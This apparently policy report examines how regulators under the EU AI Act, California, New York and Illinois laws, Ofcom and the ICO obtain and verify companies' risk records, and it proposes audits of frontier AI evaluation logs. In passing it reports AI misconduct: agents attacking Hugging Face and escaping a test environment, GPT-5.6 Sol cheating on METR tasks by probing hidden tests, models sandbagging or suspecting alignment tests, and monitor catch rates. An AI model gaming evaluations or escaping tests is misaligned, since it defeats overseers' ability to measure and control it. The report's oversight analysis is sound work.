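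All the companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers in early November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's incidents. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

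Several outlets had already reported in October that the AI Office was investigating the two companies, a claim that *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to Euronews. But when journalists in Lisbon asked Virkkunen what would come next, she replied that the first steps are always requests for information and that opening investigations is also possible. This suggests that the Commission was still at the stage of requesting information. It had announced no infringement or fine.

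Virkkunen's comments also suggest that disclosure duties do not always give a regulator the full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Fining a developer for withholding information cannot produce a record that nobody made. Still, the Commission's legal power allowed it to follow up on the gaps with its November questions without relying on the companies' goodwill.

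### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime that a model commits autonomously, or loss of control.

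Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce these risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments and the part outsiders played in them. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

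SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The Office has opened a channel for confidential filing (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office and the Attorney General can pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the CounselStack copy of the statute.

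Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report concerns.

SB 53's duty to report on internal use is more explicit than anything in the AI Act, but the state receives only a summary. Kwon and Casper stress that developers need not hand over the underlying evaluation data, details of method or raw logs, and that officials have no technical means of checking what they receive. The advocacy group ARI made the same complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), predicting that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith,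 and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That sum is small for a company with billions in revenue, and an official who sees only a summary may never discover that it is misleading.

California designed SB 53's incident reporting rules to catch losses of control, but they may not have covered the best-known one of the year, the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reports that the Act covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

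The most substantial study of how the law is working appeared on 10 November. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. They call the Act a critical first step, but find that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment and ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also regard basic matters as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

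The law mostly relies on trusting developers, with little in place to verify what they disclose. The report offers guidance on implementation and does not audit companies' filings, so it cannot establish whether the summaries are accurate. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answer, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, but if anything this makes their criticism of the current arrangements more credible. California put forward proposals on auditors the same month.

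### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. The state settled the final text in spring 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the April 2026 Mondaq article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Kwon and Casper found the Act's provisions, as they stood in January 2026, nearly identical to California's. Large developers must publish a framework and send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, again without the underlying data.

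New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Developers must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. California has no register, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers. RAISE, however, has no protections for whistleblowers, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Developers that make false statements can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

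Illinois's SB 315 follows the Californian pattern but also requires annual independent audits from 2028 to check whether developers do what they claim. California and New York currently have no such requirement. The Illinois results will come too late to guide a UK Bill drafted in 2027.

### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act mainly regulates products. Article 2 applies it to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and the European Commission defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A company that trains a model and keeps it for its own researchers may therefore have no obligations to the AI Office for that model, even if it is the company's most dangerous.

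A model used only inside the company that built it may still be covered, but this depends on a recital, a passage that explains a law without creating duties of its own. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists three conditions for an exception: the company uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not carry systemic risk. A frontier model would not meet the last condition. Kwon and Casper argue that most frontier models in real internal use would be covered, because companies nearly always connect them to tools and other systems, but they admit that key boundaries are untested. It is also hard to describe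 a model used only in a company's San Francisco offices as in service in the EU.

Even if the argument succeeds, the AI Office would learn less about models in internal use than about released ones. The duty to produce a Model Report starts when a company places a model on the market. For a model in internal use, Kwon and Casper found that regulators would mainly see the company's general framework and reports of serious incidents. They would not know how capable the model was before an incident.

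The Hugging Face case falls in this gap because most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists doubt whether the Act covers the incidents at all. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a different view, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

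This reading is convenient for the AI Office, but it would make the Office's authority depend on something going wrong. A regulator could ask about a test only after the model had broken out of it, even though the records that might have given a warning were made before the breakout. For the July breach, those records are the logs from late June and early July.

The California and New York laws cover internal use directly. Both require developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether it refers to the length of use, the volume, or how far staff rely on the results. A model can also go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding that it has, so a developer could sincerely believe that the duty hadn't started.

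### What a UK notice could add

The table compares what the four laws give the authorities and whether anyone can check it.

| Law | What the authority receives | When | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A Model Report from signatories, incident reports, and further records on request | At release, after an incident, or by the deadline in a request | The AI Office can test the model |
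| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | The same kinds of report, plus registration | From January 2027, every quarter; incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosures on the Californian pattern | Audits start in 2028 | Annual audits |

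Because of these laws, some of the information a UK regulator would want already exists. A developer that has signed the EU Code has to write a Model Report, so giving the UK a copy in response to a notice would take little extra work. The UK currently has no right to see these reports and depends on other governments to share what they collect. The Commission has to protect business secrets in its files, and only American authorities can receive California's reports. A notice would end this dependence, which matters after the summer's dispute over AISI's access to American models.

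A notice could also reach records that the other laws miss, if Parliament drafted the power to cover them. The most valuable would be test logs and risk assessments for models still in training or in internal use, which the EU can demand only under a disputed reading of its law and which the American states receive only in summary. Developers submit a Model Report when they release the model, but a notice could reach earlier results, such as those behind OpenAI's August warning about Astra. The Commission has to justify each request as necessary for checking compliance, but a UK statute could let a regulator ask what a developer knows about a danger even when it suspects no breach of the rules, as Ofcom does when it demands risk assessments for online services.

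Release decision papers are a less clear case. The Commission could probably demand one if it doubted that a developer had assessed the risks properly, so a UK right to see them would be clearer than the Commission's but not really new. An American company also might not hand over records about a model that nobody in Britain can use. Parliament can create a duty that applies abroad, but it is much easier to enforce against a company with British customers, staff or assets.

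The hardest part for a regulator is knowing what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information about a hidden model to establish its authority over that model, but needs the authority to get the information. They found this problem was worst in a 2025 US federal bill, which would let officials request code, training data and model weights from developers but would give them no way to learn that a purely internal model exists. New York's register solves half of the problem, because it lists the companies but not their models. A UK notice power would have the same weakness unless developers also had to tell the regulator when they begin training a model above a certain size or start to rely on one internally.

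## What happened when UK regulators demanded companies' risk assessments?

UK regulators have already used legal notices to make companies hand over their own assessments of their products' risks. Since 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, has collected risk assessments from social media, gaming and other online companies under the Online Safety Act 2023. In 2023 the Information Commissioner, then the data protection regulator, demanded Snap's assessment of a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The companies nearly always produced the documents, but regulators found it much harder to work out whether to believe them.

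### The duty to write comes before the notice

Sections 9 and 26 of the Online Safety Act require search services and services where users share content to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content. Sections 11 and 28 require a similar assessment of risks to children if they are likely to use the service. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025) explains that companies must record every aspect of the assessment, including how they carried it out and what they found. Section 100 lets Ofcom demand this record by sending an information notice.

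This order matters for AI. A social media company that answers a notice by saying it has no risk assessment admits that it broke the law. If Parliament gave a regulator only the power to issue such notices to frontier developers, a developer could give the same answer without admitting any breach. The regulator would get only what the developer had chosen to record or what other countries had required it to record.

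Companies rate their risk from negligible to high for each of 17 kinds of priority illegal content, such as foreign interference and child sexual abuse material. These ratings help determine which safety measures a service must adopt, so a company that rates its risks lower may have to do less. Companies must review their assessments at least once a year and update them before any significant change to the service.

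### The first 104 records

Ofcom began its programme on 3 March 2025 and asked the first companies for their records by the end of that month. Its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), published on 4 December, analysed the 104 records Ofcom received that year and found "notable issues" in how companies assessed risks and kept records.

The notices worked well. Mondaq's *New Year New Risk Assessment*, a lawyers' summary of the findings, counts 72 illegal content assessments and 32 children's assessments, totalling more than 10,000 pages. Almost all the companies replied on time, and many of the records were of high quality. However, Ofcom already supervised these companies, which were generally the largest or riskiest in their sectors, so the results are weak evidence about the other 100,000 or so services that the Act covers.

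In 69 of the 104 records, the company did not name a person responsible for the assessment. Many companies did not show that they had assessed all 17 kinds of illegal content separately, and they often sorted risks by their own terms of service instead of the legal categories. Few explained how features such as encrypted messaging made particular harms more likely. Companies gave little evidence that their safeguards worked and made little use of user complaints.

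Companies often had the weakest evidence for their low risk ratings. Ofcom wants them to choose "negligible" only when evidence shows that a harm is impossible or extremely unlikely. According to Wiggin's *What can we learn*, a law firm's guide to the findings, some companies lacked specific evidence for the lower levels they chose, and Ofcom expects a clear explanation from any company that treats missing data as a sign of no harm. A frontier developer could make the same mistake by giving a model one attempt at each hacking exercise, seeing it fail, and recording a low risk.

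Ofcom praised a games company for rating its risk of illegal hate speech as high even though it had moderators and user controls. The company based the rating on the size of its service and the number of reports about voice chat.

No service rated itself high-risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, according to *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* by techUK, a trade body for technology companies. Yet Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* reported in October 2026 that 14% of children aged 11 to 17 in an Ofcom survey said they had seen such content in the previous four weeks. This makes it hard to believe that every rating was right, though it does not prove any particular one wrong, because the survey figure covers all services together and relies on children's memories.

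### Snap's three attempts

Ofcom told 11 providers that it had serious concerns about their records. All 11 sent revised records or more information, and Ofcom asked five to reconsider their risk levels. Only Snap, which runs Snapchat, entered what Ofcom calls compliance remediation, a last chance to fix a problem before a formal investigation.

Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026) reports that Snap's first risk assessment record did not give an overall rating to every kind of priority illegal content. Ofcom also thought some of the ratings in the record might understate how likely the content was to appear. Snap revised the record, but Ofcom found that the changes did not address its concerns and told the company it was considering enforcement. Senior managers then promised a full review, and Snap submitted a third version on 1 December 2025.

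Ofcom closed the Snap case on 15 January 2026 after seeing what it called significant and meaningful change. Its enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, said Snap had made "material changes to its risk ratings across the board" (Ofcom, 2026). The higher ratings mean that Snap must put a broad range of safety measures in place. But Ofcom stated that closing the case did not mean it had found the new assessment compliant with the Act. It did not publish the old and new ratings alongside the decision, and it still had to check whether the measures protected users.

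### Remediation or punishment

The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in memory of a 14-year-old who killed herself after viewing harmful content online, thinks Ofcom was too lenient. Its *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) argues that platforms were systematically downplaying risks and that Ofcom had seen clear breaches without taking enforcement action. One major platform had rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. This was probably Snapchat, since the Foundation says Ofcom was still in remediation talks with the platform. The Foundation also found that only one of 69 illegal content assessments gave a high risk rating for the offences of encouraging or helping someone to take their own life.

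The Foundation's most important criticism is that Ofcom tacitly endorsed most platforms' ratings by asking only five platforms to reconsider theirs. The Foundation also claims that Ofcom took no enforcement action. That may go too far, because Mondaq reports that Ofcom took enforcement action against two providers after reviewing their assessments. Those two cases do little to answer the criticism about the ratings Ofcom didn't challenge.

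Ofcom defends its approach in *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*, published around the start of September 2026. It compares formal investigations to criminal court cases, which can take a long time, and argues that other methods often prevent or remedy harm more quickly, citing Snap as an example. It accepts that dialogue works only with companies that are willing to engage, and that the public sees less of the results. In the previous 18 months, it had also opened investigations involving more than a hundred services, and its online safety fines had passed £6 million.

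The Snap case supports Ofcom's position on speed, since the company rewrote its whole assessment within months. It also shows that Ofcom needed the threat of enforcement, because Snap's earlier revision was inadequate. Outsiders can't easily judge what happened at the other ten providers because UK law restricts what Ofcom can disclose about the companies it regulates. Ofcom believes this restriction encourages companies to be candid, but it also keeps critics such as the Foundation from checking whether the revised ratings are credible.

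### The second year

On 1 April 2026 Ofcom sent notices to 30 providers, covering 43 services and more than 70 risk assessments, with replies due by 31 July. Ofcom said in *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) that it would use the replies to identify gaps and drive improvements. It had already warned that it would take enforcement action against companies that had not made the necessary changes. As of early December, Ofcom does not appear to have published its findings, so it is too early to tell whether a year of feedback produced better assessments.

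In October Ofcom opened a case that is closer to the release of a new AI model. It is investigating whether Meta properly assessed the risks of Instants, an Instagram feature for photos that disappear after viewing, before launching it in May (Ofcom, 2026). Meta replied that it had conducted "a risk analysis" and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch, according to NDTV's *UK Regulator Probes Meta's Instagram Instants, 1st Under Online Safety Act*. The case may depend on whether that analysis met the legal standard.

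Ofcom opened the investigation about five months after the feature reached users. An annual request for records can easily miss a product that launches between deadlines. A frontier developer can release a product within weeks of a worrying test result, as OpenAI did with Astra, so a regulator that collected risk assessments once a year would often read them after the release.

### Fines for missing and inaccurate replies

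Ofcom has also fined companies for inaccurate answers to its requests. In July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million for supplying inaccurate data about its parental controls. In March 2025 it fined Fenix International, which owns OnlyFans, £1.05 million for saying that its facial age estimation tool required further proof of age from anyone who appeared to be under 23, when the threshold was actually 20. Ofcom made both requests under earlier rules for video-sharing platforms.

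In both cases Ofcom learned of the mistake from the company. The figures had looked plausible, and nothing in the replies revealed the error. The fines punished the companies for the errors and for how they handled them, but did not show that Ofcom could find an error that a company wanted to hide.

Other companies did not answer. Ofcom fined the provider of Im.ge, a file-sharing service, £20,000 for failing to comply with two requests, one covering its illegal content risk assessment, according to Mondaq's *December online safety roundup*. Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules* reports that Ofcom also penalised the message board 4chan for several breaches, including failing to carry out a suitable risk assessment, and ordered it to complete one.

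These fines are far below the maximum under the Online Safety Act, which is £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Im.ge's £20,000 fine was presumably low because the company is small, but TikTok's £1.875 million fine was tiny for a company of its size. A frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of pounds might prefer a fine like that to disclosing a result that could delay a release.

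### The High Court backs Ofcom's notices

Meta, X and TikTok instead challenged Ofcom in court. In February 2026 Ofcom had sent them notices demanding detailed data on content moderation, including how many posts they had removed or restricted and how many users had seen harmful content. X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and claimed complying would cost millions of pounds, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*.

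The High Court dismissed the challenges on 30 October 2026, in the first judgment on Ofcom's information powers under the Act. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains the reasoning. Ofcom decides what information it needs, and the court asks only whether that decision was rational. The court judges for itself whether a notice is proportionate, but a company that objects must prove how much work the notice adds to its existing duties. The three companies had pointed to their overall compliance costs, which was not enough. The judges added that a company's size is not evidence of extra burden, because size creates the risks that Ofcom monitors.

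A frontier developer would struggle to resist a similar UK notice by arguing that it was too much work, particularly if the notice asked for documents the developer already had to write for the EU. Under section 100, Ofcom can also send notices to anyone it believes holds relevant information, so it could probably question an AI developer about a chatbot that another company runs on a social media service, though only for online safety purposes.

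The court did not decide whether a notice's proportionality depends on the cumulative effect of repeated requests or on the penalties for not complying, or how much weight either should carry. The challenge also delayed Ofcom's access to the data. LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* reported that the companies would now have to provide it, about eight months after Ofcom asked, a delay longer than the gap between some generations of AI models.

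### Snap's chatbot and the Information Commissioner

The Information Commissioner's investigation of Snap is the closest of these cases to frontier AI. It concerned My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that uses OpenAI's technology. Data protection law requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If the assessment indicates that the risk would stay high despite the company's safeguards, the company must consult the Commissioner before it starts.

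Snap launched My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all its UK users on 19 April. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the Commissioner's staff then asked informally to see Snap's risk assessment. Snap called it a "live document" and "was not minded to share it at this stage". On 19 May the Commissioner issued an information notice requiring Snap to provide every version.

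A week later, Snap sent a version of its risk assessment dated that day, and on 31 May it sent three earlier versions with parts blacked out. The first of these was dated three days before the launch, and the third was dated the same day as the notice. Snap had hidden links to internal files because it feared a security breach, and it told the Commissioner that the missing parts were not material. It later explained that the linked files contained its detailed privacy and risk assessments. Snap provided unredacted copies of all four versions on 5 June, and on 23 June the Commissioner issued a second notice asking for specified files from those listed in the assessments.

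All four versions of Snap's risk assessment recorded that My AI posed a high risk to users aged 13 to 17 even after safeguards, and that Snap had accepted the risk. Snap had not consulted the Information Commissioner. In October 2023 he announced provisional findings of a "worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users (ICO, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). He proposed to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until it had written an adequate assessment.

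Snap replied that the high rating was a clerical error. A senior executive signed a witness statement saying that meetings held just before the launch had put the risk to children at medium, and that staff had recorded the rating wrongly and copied the mistake into each new version. The Commissioner noted some inconsistency in Snap's account and observed that nobody had spotted this important error in four versions, although Snap described its process as rigorous, but he accepted the explanation. He cited no minutes of the meetings in his decision. Minutes written at the time would have been much stronger evidence than a statement made after the regulator had objected, so a notice to a frontier developer should cover underlying records as well as the finished risk assessment.

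On 22 November 2023 Snap submitted a fifth version of its risk assessment, which the Commissioner found compliant in May 2024. Earlier versions had given one-word ratings without reasons. The new one described seven risks, explained each rating, and considered alternative safeguards. Snap also rewrote the notice that users see when they first open My AI and let parents switch the chatbot off on their teenagers' accounts.

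The Commissioner stressed that he was not endorsing Snap's conclusions. He made no finding, for example, on Snap's argument that people would, if anything, be more cautious about what they told a chatbot than about what they typed into a search engine. Snap had complied by considering the question and writing down its reasoning. My AI had been available for almost 15 months by the time of the decision.

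### Ratings that paper could not test

The regulators could tell from the documents alone when an assessment was incomplete or lacked reasons, but not whether a well-argued rating of "low" was correct. Their notices led Snap to write two much better assessments.

Ofcom was in a stronger position when it had its own evidence. In May, TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children (Bir, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube 'still not safe enough' for children, warns UK watchdog*). Ofcom disagreed because its survey had found that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds encountered harmful content in a four-week period, and that secondary school children who had seen such content named TikTok most often. Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok in July. It is also exploring the use of inspection powers to verify what platforms report, according to the campaign group CARE (2026, *Ofcom increases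 scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety*).

An AI regulator could not survey users of an unreleased model. Outside tests such as AISI's would be the nearest equivalent, and without them the regulator would mainly be judging how well the developer had argued its case.

A well-argued risk assessment may also become weaker evidence that a company has thought carefully about the risk. The Molly Rose Foundation reports that Ofcom did not object to Meta using generative AI to produce its risk assessments, as long as the results were suitable and sufficient. Frontier developers have the best access to such tools, and could use them to write a long, well-reasoned assessment of a danger that their staff had barely examined.

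## How could a regulator tell whether the records are complete and accurate?

A regulator would find a frontier developer's test results as hard to check as Ofcom found Snap's risk ratings. However, nearly every evaluation of an AI model runs on the developer's computers, which keep logs that are not written to persuade a regulator. The strongest checks compare the records the developer submits with these logs.

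### How a truthful file can mislead

Take the imaginary model with its 40 hacking exercises and its threshold of 24. Suppose a regulator demands the results and the developer sends a file in which every number is correct. The file could still mislead in several ways:

- The developer ran the whole test eight times and reports only the six runs that stayed below the threshold.
- Testers gave the model one attempt at each exercise and no tools, so the file contains a score of 9 and nobody ever measured the 21.
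- The scoring rule counts an exercise as solved only if the model succeeds in at least half of its 20 attempts, which turns a score of 21 into 12.
- The tests date from March, and the developer trained the model for two more months before releasing it.
- The testers noted that they had run out of time and that the true score might be higher, but the risk assessment gives the score without the warning.

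Test results could mislead a regulator by accident, without anyone lying, because they depend on the software and computing budget used. In November 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it completes half the time tasks that would take a skilled person that long. When METR ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, instead of its usual test software, preliminary results put the figure below an hour. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the budget on AISI's simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

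It can be hard to test the right version of a model even when the developer and the outside evaluator both want to. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the later version was final, and a day later it warned that a bug might have affected the results. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. A developer's own staff work under the same time pressure, and if a file does not name the exact version tested, the regulator can't be sure which version the results describe.

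Test results can also mislead if they cover only a model with its safeguards switched on, because the model may be more dangerous once someone gets past them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, criticises reports that give only these results. It also notes that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to get a good score on a general benchmark. In a test for dangerous abilities, a company would be tempted to report the variant that scored lowest.

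### Three time horizons for one model

A scoring rule can change a result more than a reader would expect. On 26 June 2026 METR (2026) published its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same test software. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts.

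| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and the highest is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated has a defect. Counting them as failures ignores the possibility that the model could have done the work honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about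 a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A developer that told a regulator "METR measured 11.3 hours" would be telling the truth but leaving out most of what the regulator needed to know, including that METR does not consider the figure robust.

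Treating cheating as failure has had a growing effect on METR's estimates. It cut the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. OpenAI reports that the estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6, and for Sol it fell from over 270 hours to 11.3. The direction is clear, although the figures are not strictly comparable because METR changed its set of tasks between the first and last of these measurements.

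METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on confidential information. A regulator with the transcripts and a statutory power would not need OpenAI's permission to apply its own rule or publish the range.

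### An index of every evaluation begun

To find choices like these, a regulator should first ask for an index of every evaluation begun on the model, including those that crashed and those that staff stopped or discarded. Each entry would give the start date, the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the scoring rule, the tools and computing budget, the number of attempts and the result. If the developer left the evaluation out of its risk assessment, the entry would also give the reason.

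McCaslin and colleagues ask for much of this in published reports, including the exact version, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. They also want reports to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean, which would preserve warnings that summaries tend to leave out. Their standard covers only how well a company reports its tests, so a report on a badly designed test could meet it.

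Staff should write each entry when the run starts, before anyone knows the result. Someone who compiles the list six months later will forget some failed runs, and may be more likely to forget the awkward ones. The duty to keep the index therefore has to exist before the notice arrives, as the Online Safety Act's duty to write a risk assessment does.

The index should also cover every version of the model, not just the one on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside verification of developers' safety claims, warns against auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A company may have internal research models, previews for partners and versions fine-tuned for particular customers. An auditor could correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

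Once it has the index, the regulator can ask for full records of selected runs. Full records of every run would be too much to review, since one agent's transcript can be millions of tokens long. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of disclosure for internal evaluations, from the developer's assertions about its results up to full reports with methods and thresholds, along with red-team transcripts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed that developers give governments the code and data behind their safety evaluations and records of all safety incidents. Three of its ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, so people inside at least one developer thought such reporting was practical.

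### Matching the index against the logs

The developer writes the index, so the regulator needs something to compare it with. A large computing cluster normally records when each job started, whose account it used, how many chips it occupied and which files it loaded. Many evaluations send requests to a copy of the model that is already running, so they do not start a job of their own. To find these, the regulator also needs access logs, which record who used the model and when. It can then list all activity involving the model, remove whatever the index accounts for, and ask the developer about the rest.

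Many of the runs missing from the records will have innocent explanations. An engineer may have been checking that the test software worked, or a machine may have failed after ten seconds. A missing run is therefore a reason to ask questions but does not prove concealment. The regulator should also look at some jobs that the developer has not labelled as evaluations, because otherwise the developer could hide a test by calling it something else.

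*Frontier AI Auditing* describes compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses all its computing power, as technically challenging. In less demanding audits, it expects auditors to rely on the company's own statements about its computing use. It recommends that auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. Parliament could give an AI regulator a similar power, so that a developer could not benefit from deleting its logs.

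### Checking 59 entries

If the logs and the index use the same run numbers, software can compare every entry. But someone still has to open individual records to see what each job was and whether the file describes it correctly. Nobody can do that for thousands of runs, so the regulator has to check a sample.

Suppose the logs contain 2,000 evaluation runs and the developer has left 100 of them, or 5%, out of its file. A log entry chosen at random has a 95% chance of being one that the file includes. The chance that 59 random entries are all in the file is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

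0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5% of a developer's test runs are missing from its records, a regulator that checks 59 randomly chosen runs against those records has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing run. If only 1% were missing, the regulator would need to check about 299 runs for the same chance. The sample size needed depends mainly on the share of runs that are missing and hardly at all on the total number of runs.

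Now suppose the regulator draws its 59 entries from the file the developer submitted. The file contains only runs the developer included, so every entry will have a match in the logs. The regulator will find no missing runs, even if it checks all 1,900. According to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US body that oversees company auditors, an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement, for example because the procedure does not suit the objective.

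If all 59 log entries appear in the file, the regulator can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the runs are missing. That may not be good enough. When METR re-scored only 14 of 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or just under 4%, the time horizon fell by more than a quarter. A developer that left out a similar share of its runs could change its result just as much.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single run that the developer deliberately deleted from its file. If the developer deleted one run out of 2,000, a sample of 59 would have about a 3% chance of including it. The regulator should therefore also pick some entries deliberately, such as the runs with the largest budgets, the last runs before release and any that staff stopped early. The developer should not know in advance which ones the regulator will pick.

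### Scoring the transcripts again

The regulator can select runs, read their transcripts and apply its own scoring rule. In METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor built on GPT-5 read the 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. METR's staff then read those 27 and confirmed 14. The monitor had caught 95% of the cheating cases METR already knew about from other models, but only 79% of the artificial examples of sandbagging METR had prepared. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms. A regulator that relied on a similar monitor should have people read some of the transcripts the monitor did not flag.

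Re-scoring can also raise a result. When METR excluded seven tasks it had found to be faulty, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. But METR acknowledges that the procedure was biased, because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. To avoid the same mistake, a regulator should choose its scoring rule before it reads the transcripts and apply it to both successful and failed runs.

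Transcripts are more useful if they include the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given some outside assessors direct access to reasoning, which helped them find sandbagging and scheming that they might otherwise have missed. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control samples. A regulator who saw only the scores would not have known about this suspicion.

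### Repeating selected tests

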